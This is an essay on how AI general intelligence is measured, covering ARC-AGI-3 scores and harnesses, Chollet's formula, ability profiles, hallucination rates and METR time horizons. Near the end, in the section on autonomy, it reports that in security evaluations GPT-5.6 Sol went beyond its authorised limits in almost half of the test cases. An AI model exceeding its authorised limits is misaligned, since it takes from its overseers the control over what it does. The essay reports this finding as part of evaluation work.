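An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex keep the model's private reasoning as part of the conversation and summarise the conversation when it gets too long, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). This summarising, which OpenAI calls "compaction", lets the model carry on, but the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

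Notes work well for facts such as the client's currency. They seem less suited to skills, because much of what an experienced accountant knows is hard to write down. Code is an exception, because a program records a method exactly. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write code while playing an unfamiliar maze game, Astra wrote a program for finding its way, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. A harness that kept those programs would let Astra keep much of its skill when it started the same game again, though Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call that a workaround.

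Developers have good reasons not to let a model's weights change as people use it. Training a neural network on new material can damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One model also serves millions of people, so a mistake or a secret picked up from one of them could reach the rest. Developers can train a later version on records of past sessions, but an assistant that has to wait for the next release to learn from a session is a poor substitute for a colleague who remembers it the next day.

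Some experimental systems change their own adjustable values while they work. The best entries in the 2024 ARC Prize competition used test-time training, adjusting a model on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that this method scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the winner four years earlier had scored about 20%. In 2025 a team from Nvidia won with 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using test-time training on a model with only four billion adjustable values.

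These programs adapt to the puzzle they are solving. A continual learner would also have to keep what it learned, use it to do better on later puzzles, and not get worse at earlier ones, which the competitions didn't test for.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet argues that developers can buy skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he therefore divides what a system achieves by what it had to work with. For each task, the contribution to intelligence is roughly

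skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

He averages this over many tasks, giving more weight to the ones people consider valuable. Skill is the system's average score on new situations within the task. He defines the other terms using the shortest program that would do the task well enough, which has length *H*.

- **Priors** are the share of *H* that the learner's starting state already supplies. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
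- **Experience** is the relevant new information that practice offers, added up step by step and divided by *H*. Repetition costs nothing once the learner has absorbed the information, but it counts again for a learner that missed it the first time.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of *H* still missing when one has both the starting state and the simplest program that would have succeeded in practice.

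Chollet gives a small example of the last term. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that only positive numbers are "true". The next point, −0.1, is also labeled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

Suppose two systems learn a new game and finish with the same score of 0.8. The shortest good program for the game is 1,000 bits long, and each system starts with 200 of those bits. Each round of practice offers 30 bits that are new to the system. The quick learner needs 10 rounds, or 300 bits of experience. The slow learner needs 100 rounds, or 3,000 bits, assuming for simplicity that every round still offers it 30 new bits. Both have to work out the other 500 bits themselves. A third system reaches the same score because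 its developer trained it on close copies of the game.

| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Trained on close copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank all three equally, but on Chollet's measure the quick learner scores about six times as high as the slow one and about nineteen times as high as the one with the special training.

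Nobody can calculate these numbers for a person or an LLM, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests and says that other definitions may be valid. In his set-up, the learner starts each task from scratch. He says one could extend it to learning over a lifetime, but as it stands, the formula gives higher scores for faster learning and doesn't measure whether the learner remembers anything afterwards.

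### What an ARC-AGI-3 game is like

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are Chollet's attempt to put this idea into practice. The tasks require only knowledge that nearly everyone has from early childhood, for instance that objects don't vanish and that some pursue goals. People and machines should then start with similar relevant knowledge, so a difference in results should reflect how well they learn.

The grid puzzles of the first two editions stopped working well for this purpose. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers. Its reasoning named the right colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The foundation concluded that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training, whether or not Google intended that. A high score could then be like the third column of the table.

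ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. In the maze game that Astra wrote programs for, a player has to learn by trial and error what the keys do, where to go and which moving shapes are dangerous. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

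The score depends on how many actions a player takes to finish each level, compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 40 gets about 6%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. Later levels count for more, and the foundation normally stops a run at five times the human number of actions. Only moves count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

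The baseline for a score of 100% is the median among players who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck and doesn't represent an average person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two members of the public finished each one. It reports 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. All ten people who played one of these games finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

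In a forum post, momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get a striking result. That seems too harsh, because the models of March 2026 would have done badly by any reasonable measure. But the criticism of the human figure is fair, and it now makes the machines' scores look better by comparison. The private games are harder than the public ones for people too, so the average tester would probably score below 48% on them.

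### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Progress on these games was very fast. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, as reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation then changed its baseline from the second-best player to the median player, which raised the best score at release to 0.50%. Astra came out in September.

| Model | Harness | Score on private games |
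|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official harness at release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Astra's two scores differ because the two setups let the model keep different information between moves. Under the Standard harness, it can write notes to carry forward, but it loses its private reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and compacts long histories, as OpenAI's own products do.

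Keeping the model's earlier reasoning improved scores more than raising its reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result at maximum effort under the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, it scored higher on "none" (35.2%) than on "low" (17.5%), possibly because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible notes, which are kept.

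OpenAI had complained about this in July, before Astra existed. At the time, the official harness also dropped the oldest moves once a history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text.

There is a good case for using the adapter. A person playing one of these games remembers why she made her last move, but under the Standard harness a model carries over only its notes from one turn to the next. That setup is also far from how anyone uses these models at work.

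ARC Prize also has good reasons for using the Standard harness. It gives every company's model the same interface, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The foundation has also had bad experiences with harnesses that outside researchers built for particular games. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for any game, so this concern hardly applies to it.

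Live Science describes the adapter as proprietary and closed to rival developers, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that it uses documented features any developer can call. Both could be right, since any developer can use the features with OpenAI's models but competitors can't run their own models on them. The 62.7% is therefore the figure to use when comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% better shows what Astra can do in software designed for it. TNW points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses.

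Even the lower figure is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, and Astra got it on harder games. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

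It is less clear how much the result reflects learning from little experience, because the score counts only what happens after a game starts. The private games are new to Astra, but the foundation can't see OpenAI's training data, so it can't tell whether Astra practiced on thousands of similar games, which would help. Perception may also matter, since people see a picture while models get text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation holds that reading the grids was never the obstacle, because models could solve the same games with the right harness. If perception was a large part of the difficulty, the early scores understated how well models could learn.

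Chollet's paper mentions that efficiency can also be measured in computing, time and energy. Astra uses a lot of computing. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

The foundation doesn't call Astra AGI because, by its definition, an AGI must learn every skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 covers one narrow kind of skill, in small and predictable worlds. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". But in April Chollet had said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, and ARC Prize now describes Astra as that kind of progress.

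The benchmark also doesn't test lasting memory. Astra's notes carry over between levels but not between games. The human testers played about nine games in a session, so they could get better at this sort of puzzle with practice. ARC Prize's scores don't show whether Astra would improve with the same opportunity.

### How much experience people and machines need

Sample efficiency describes how much experience a learner needs, and LLMs look very inefficient in training. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 100 million by age 14. Talkie, the model trained on text published before 1931, learned from 260 billion tokens. That is roughly two thousand times as much language, even allowing for tokens that are only parts of words, and leading models train on far more.

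The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machines. A child also sees, touches and moves, and may take in more raw data through the eyes than an LLM gets from text. (Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so sight can't account for most of the difference.) A leading LLM also learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming. Chollet's measure would count only the information relevant to a given task, and nobody knows how much of the training text is relevant.

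Some defenders of LLMs say that people had a long training too, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that evolution can pass on very little information, only what affects survival and stays true for a very long time, so Chollet doesn't expect people to be born with much specifically human knowledge. The size of the genome supports him. Its roughly three billion letters fit into 750 megabytes and have to specify the whole body, while Talkie's 13 billion values take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each.

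But a small amount of information can make a big difference if it specifies a good way of learning. Evolution arrived at the human brain after countless animals had lived and died with worse ones. In that respect, it is more like the engineers who design a network and its training method than like the training itself, and the engineers' work is also part of the machine's starting point. Chollet's formula gives the same result whether evolution is classed as training or as prior knowledge, because it adds the two together. The real disagreement is about how much relevant information a newborn brain contains, which neither side can measure.

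Chen and colleagues don't need to settle this, because by their standard a system that learned slowly can still be intelligent. That standard is reasonable for skills a system already has, just as someone who took twenty years to learn Hungarian can still speak it. It is less convincing for unfamiliar tasks, where a slow learner will fail before it has had enough practice. On such tasks, Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 supports their position better than any argument about evolution, because it suggests that a system can be very slow to train and still learn some new things quickly afterwards.

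The same result counts against the claim in the foundation's March paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, that LLMs' reasoning depends on how much they know about a subject, whereas human reasoning doesn't. The games call for almost no knowledge, and within six months a model was playing them better than most people. The claim about humans also seems too strong, since a doctor reasons better about symptoms than an equally clever physicist. A work task that takes months to learn would be a harder test of this difference between LLMs and humans, and a model that forgets each session would need very good notes to pass it.

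### Zenil's tests of abstraction and prediction

Hector Zenil of King's College London reached a more negative conclusion about LLMs. He and his colleagues tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other models on prediction and on abstraction, which means reducing data to its essential features. Someone who sees 2, 4, 8, 16 can replace the list with the rule "keep doubling" and predict the next number, but no rule shorter than the list itself can reproduce random digits. Some tasks required the models to infer the process that had produced the data.

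In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, Zenil says the models did poorly as problems of the same type became more complex. He thinks they combine things they have seen before and can do nothing new when those run out. Some newer models also did worse than their predecessors. He takes this as a sign that deeper abilities have suffered because developers now train for tests of humanlike behaviour, among which he includes ARC-AGI.

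The decline in newer models suggests that progress on popular benchmarks needn't carry over to other kinds of reasoning. But people also do worse as problems get more complex. Zenil tested for superintelligence, which he defines as flawless abstraction and prediction, and he says humans don't meet this standard. To learn whether machines fall short of people, he would have to give people the same problems.

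Zenil and Chollet also disagree about what to look for, although both define their measures using short programs. Zenil considers compression central to intelligence and describes the history of science as a search for shorter and shorter explanations. Chollet thinks the shortest account of past data can leave a learner unprepared, as the rule about positive numbers did. A model could therefore do badly on Zenil's tests and well on Chollet's, or the reverse.

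Zenil is less dismissive of LLMs than his results might suggest. He told Nautilus that they do something more interesting than matching patterns, including some very basic abstract reasoning. He also said that the people who expected more data to produce intelligence were "more right than I believed". He attributes the recent mathematical proofs to LLMs combined with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, a combination he had long argued machines would need.

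## Uneven ability, reliability and long tasks

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, somebody asked Demis Hassabis whether AI systems had matched human intelligence. "I don't think we are there yet," he replied, according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. He named three gaps:

- Models hardly change after training, so they can't learn continually from new experience.
- They can handle short tasks but can't form coherent plans that span years.
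- They are inconsistent. They can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make simple errors when someone words a question differently.

The first gap was still open in the main commercial LLMs in late 2026. The third gap is a common objection to the claim that machines have general intelligence. A person who can solve olympiad problems can also do school arithmetic. If a machine can solve olympiad problems but can't reliably do school arithmetic, its olympiad success may come from something narrower than general intelligence.

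### Jagged intelligence

Melanie Mitchell called this unevenness "jagged intelligence" in The Yale Review in June 2026. In people, skill at one kind of problem often predicts skill at similar kinds, but in LLMs it may not. One of her examples is a word problem from researchers at Apple. A boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. A model that treats the last detail as an instruction subtracts five and answers 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this.

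The Apple results date from 2025, so they are not evidence about GPT-6 Astra or other models of late 2026. More recent evidence of unevenness mostly concerns harder work. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs between August and October 2026, but in only 25% at writing software for running models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a jagged frontier. But most programmers would also find the monitoring easier, so these figures don't show that the agents' unevenness differs from a person's.

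Live Science reports that Astra was much better at mathematics than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did worse on Artificial Analysis's tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. People don't usually get worse at tasks like these as they get better at mathematics.

OpenAI has also published a consistency figure for its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. If the model had the same chance of success on every question, that chance would be about 91% per attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625), and repeating the work and comparing answers would catch most mistakes. If it instead always succeeded on some questions and always failed on others, comparing answers would catch no mistakes.

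### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Mitchell mentions confident summaries of books that don't exist. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing for hallucination by asking about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened.

Models still hallucinate, though less than before. Live Science reports that OpenAI measured a rate of 4.2% for Astra, down from 12.2% for Sol. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for Astra, down from 92%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who criticised "benchmaxxing", noticed that OpenAI had briefly changed its figure to 2.0%.

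Rates this far apart can describe the same behaviour, depending on which questions are included. Suppose a model answers 92 out of 100 questions correctly, makes up answers to four and says it doesn't know the other four. It made up answers to 4% of all the questions but half of those it couldn't answer. The first rate is more useful to someone asking routine questions, while the second better measures whether the model can recognise the limits of its knowledge.

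### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues measured unevenness more systematically. They took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests relate. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total, so the table gives points out of ten.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
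|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
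| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick out the largest number in a list | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Both models got no points for avoiding hallucinations, which counts for four of the ten points for memory retrieval.

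GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its profile is out of date. Researchers still use it for lack of anything newer, as in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026). Later models would presumably score higher. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that Astra could do this. But adaptation is worth only one point out of 100. Long-term memory storage is worth ten, and a model's score on it would depend largely on whether the testers allowed saved notes.

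*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the equal weights are a choice. Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, published a list of human abilities that counts memory storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and kept equal weights, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

### The average or the lowest score

An average can hide an ability that is almost absent. Suppose system A scores 86% on all ten abilities, while system B scores 95% on nine of them and 5% on storing new memories. The table combines their scores in four ways. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals.

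| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 86% | 86% |
| Geometric mean | 86% | 71% |
| Harmonic mean | 86% | 34% |
| Lowest score | 86% | 5% |

Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* against using the ordinary average, because it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. He says human abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs lasting memory. He proposes combining the results from a range of averaging methods, from the harmonic mean to the ordinary average. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%.

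Fourati also rejects the lowest score as a measure because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a lowest score of zero, so this measure shows no progress between them.

His own method has a related problem. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. Nobody can measure an ability precisely enough to justify choosing one replacement value over the other.

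Judging general intelligence by the lowest score also leads to odd conclusions about people. A deaf person would score close to zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. But he needed care for the rest of his life. The weakest necessary ability matters most for judging whether a machine could take over a person's whole job, while the average is a better guide to how much it can do with help.

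Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by requiring a score of 100% for AGI, so the average only measures how far a system is from that threshold. But many healthy, well-educated adults would probably score below 100% too.

### Small errors over many steps

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time can still fail at most long tasks. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the system completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times) and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

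If the system notices and repairs half of its errors, its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises to about 61%, and if it repairs nine out of ten, to about 90%. Error correction is one reason agents do well at programming and formal proofs, where a failed test or a message from Lean reveals many mistakes. A wrong assumption in a business plan may not show up for months. TechRadar reports that assignments OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

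The assumption of independent steps is also too simple. It implies that if agents succeed at 46% of tasks lasting about three hours, they should succeed at about 21% of tasks twice as long. In OpenAI's October figures, the success rate fell much less, from 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for the agents, which can do some long tasks dependably and fail at some short ones. OpenAI's staff may also choose which long tasks to give them. The figures still fit Mitchell's description of jagged ability.

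### METR's time horizons

METR, whose time horizons appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks that take people longer and longer. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve crosses 50%. The model may need much less time to do the same task.

The horizon has grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Its horizon at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes.

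METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires enough tasks that the model fails. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, so the estimate for that model was 12 hours with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

The 80% figures are uncertain too. The curve has only two adjustable values, so METR can't fit the 50% and 80% horizons separately, and better performance on long tasks can lower the 80% figure, as METR (2026) acknowledges. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

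Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and does not measure reliability, and he asks for figures at 95% and 99%. METR replies in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend to be similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But an employer deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised needs to know the horizon itself as well as its trend.

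The human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR averages only the times of successful human attempts. Counting the failed ones would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be anything from 7 to 37 hours. The horizons' growth rate hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

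METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

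### Tests and real work

The update also included open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Unlike the kiwi problem, designing a useful test is hard for people too. These failures suggest that the main weakness of recent models is judgement on tasks where no program can check the answer, more than simple questions.

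Most of METR's earlier tasks were easier to judge. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. METR has also found that agents' results drop substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

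In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with data from inside the companies and calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for that would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam had to adjust OpenAI's data for unclear requests and faulty tools, so his exact figures are open to dispute, but a gap that large is hard to explain away.

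These results don't directly measure Hassabis's second gap, planning over years, because no test lasts that long. For shorter projects, METR ran an experiment in the summer that gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up a small LLM's training, which volunteers had already made much faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents were better value than people on small budgets, up to about $3,300 for the best agent, and that people achieved more on larger ones. The models were older than Astra, and METR's estimate of the human cost is very rough.

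### Human errors and machine errors

Chen and colleagues excuse machines' mistakes and gaps because people have them too. They treat hallucination similarly, noting that people also remember things that never happened. Wording affects people too. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers, and usually fewer than one in ten choose correctly. Most people succeed when the rule is about who may drink beer, although the logic is the same. So Hassabis's objection can't be that general intelligence is never sensitive to wording.

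People and machines find some of the same tasks difficult. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether models would succeed. But Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, found that the relationship was uneven. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the machines.

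Models and people differ more clearly in confidence. In Loru and colleagues' comparison of news-source ratings, the models tended to answer firmly where people held back. Some people claim to have heard of things that don't exist, but few would summarise an imaginary book chapter by chapter. Loru and colleagues tested models that are now old, and the newer hallucination rates suggest this difference is shrinking.

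Misplaced confidence also makes errors harder to correct. A bookkeeper who is unsure of a figure can check it or ask a colleague, but nothing prompts a model to check a guess that it treats as a fact. Pointing out that people also make mistakes is therefore a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but a weaker one to the complaint that machines fail to notice their mistakes.

A fair test would give people and current models the same problems in several wordings, on several occasions, and have them rate their confidence each time. If the models failed on the same wordings as people and rated their confidence as accurately, the objection that models are inconsistent would be much weaker.

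### Whether intelligence requires autonomy

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that LLMs have no lasting goals of their own and depend on people to set their tasks, check the results and correct them. Chen and colleagues answer that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. That seems right about choosing goals, since a retired engineer who gives advice only when asked is no less intelligent than one who volunteers it.

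Checking one's own work, correcting it and keeping to a plan are abilities, and a person who always needed someone else to do them would seem less capable. Time horizons partly measure these abilities, because an agent that loses track of its aim or misses its own errors will fail at long tasks.

Acting without instructions can also be a sign of poor judgement. Live Science reports that in OpenAI's security evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised limits in almost half of the test cases, while Astra did so in none. Sol's greater independence in those tests is not evidence that it is more intelligent than Astra.

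## Understanding the physical world

Some critics think that success with proofs, grid games and software, which all exist inside a computer, leaves out something basic. They make three separate complaints: that systems trained mainly on text have no world model, that these systems don't understand cause and effect, and that intelligence requires a body. One can be true without the others. For example, people can use a barometer to predict storms without knowing that pushing the needle won't bring rain, and a person who can no longer move still knows what happens to a dropped plate.

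### Why LeCun thinks text is not enough

In *World Models*, his slides for an April lecture, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can win mathematics olympiads but can't clear a dinner table, which any ten-year-old can do. Part of his answer is that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by eye as a typical LLM learns from. The LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries about one byte a second, that amounts to 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

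These figures measure the amount of data but not how useful it is. Most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before, while people usually write down what they think is worth mentioning. LeCun says that blind children get their data through touch, but touch probably carries far less data than sight. Many leading models now also learn from images, so an argument about text alone doesn't apply to them.

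His argument about planning is stronger. He says that LLM agents choose actions without predicting what those actions will do. He wants machines to use a world model to predict the results of possible actions, then search for a sequence that reaches the goal. In his example, a professor in a New York office wants to get to Paris. She uses a high-level model to decide to go to the airport and a lower-level one to plan how to reach the street and find a taxi, since people don't plan such a trip one muscle movement at a time.

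LeCun also thinks a world model should ignore details that nobody could predict. A network that predicts video pixel by pixel tends to produce a blur. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. One such system, V-JEPA 2, learned from a million hours of video. Its developers, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, report that after further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how arms in two unfamiliar laboratories should pick up and place objects. The transfer to new laboratories is impressive, though the task is simple.

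LeCun has a financial interest in this approach. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that within five years people might at best be convinced that the work was on a good path.

LeCun's description of LLM agents also seems too sweeping. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for ARC Prize's maze game were a small world model, even though nobody had designed Astra to work the way he proposes.

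### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning: noticing which things occur together, predicting what an action would do, and imagining what would have happened if something had been different.

Suppose half of all days are mild and half are hot. Without cooling, a room would average 22°C on mild days and 32°C on hot days. An air conditioner cools the room by 6°C, and the owner runs it on every hot day and never on a mild one.

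| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How warm is the room when the machine is on? | 26°C on average, against 22°C when it is off |
| Doing | What if the owner ran it every day? | 21°C on average, against 27°C if she never ran it |
| Imagining | Yesterday it was on and the room was 25°C. What if it had been off? | 31°C |

Someone who knew only the room's temperatures and the hours the air conditioner ran might conclude that air conditioners heat rooms. Adding weather records wouldn't show what the machine does, because it never ran on a mild day. Someone would have to switch it on when the owner wouldn't, or know how it works. Answering the last question also requires combining that knowledge with what happened yesterday, when the weather was slightly cooler than on an average hot day.

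An LLM can learn about cause and effect, not just correlations, from text that other people wrote, because some of that text describes experiments and how machines work. For example, it can learn that air conditioners cool rooms without ever switching one on. AI agents can also test things themselves, at least on a computer, where they can run code and see what changes.

In their Nature comment, Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to correctly answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. LeCun similarly defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention. The two sides disagree mainly about whether answers in words are enough to show that a system has a world model.

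Correct answers to familiar questions are weak evidence that a system understands the physical world, because it may be repeating what people have written. Thousands of people have written that glasses break on stone floors, for example. Questions with unusual objects or made-up numbers are a better test, but even then the system could be using a learned shortcut that fails elsewhere.

### Looking for world models inside networks

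One way to investigate is to look inside a network. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then recovered the positions of the pieces using a probe, a simple program for reading information from a network's internal activity. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites this as evidence that a system can develop a model of a world just by predicting the next token. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) mentions a similar finding about geographical coordinates, but it also mentions studies in which models failed to keep track of a situation over several steps.

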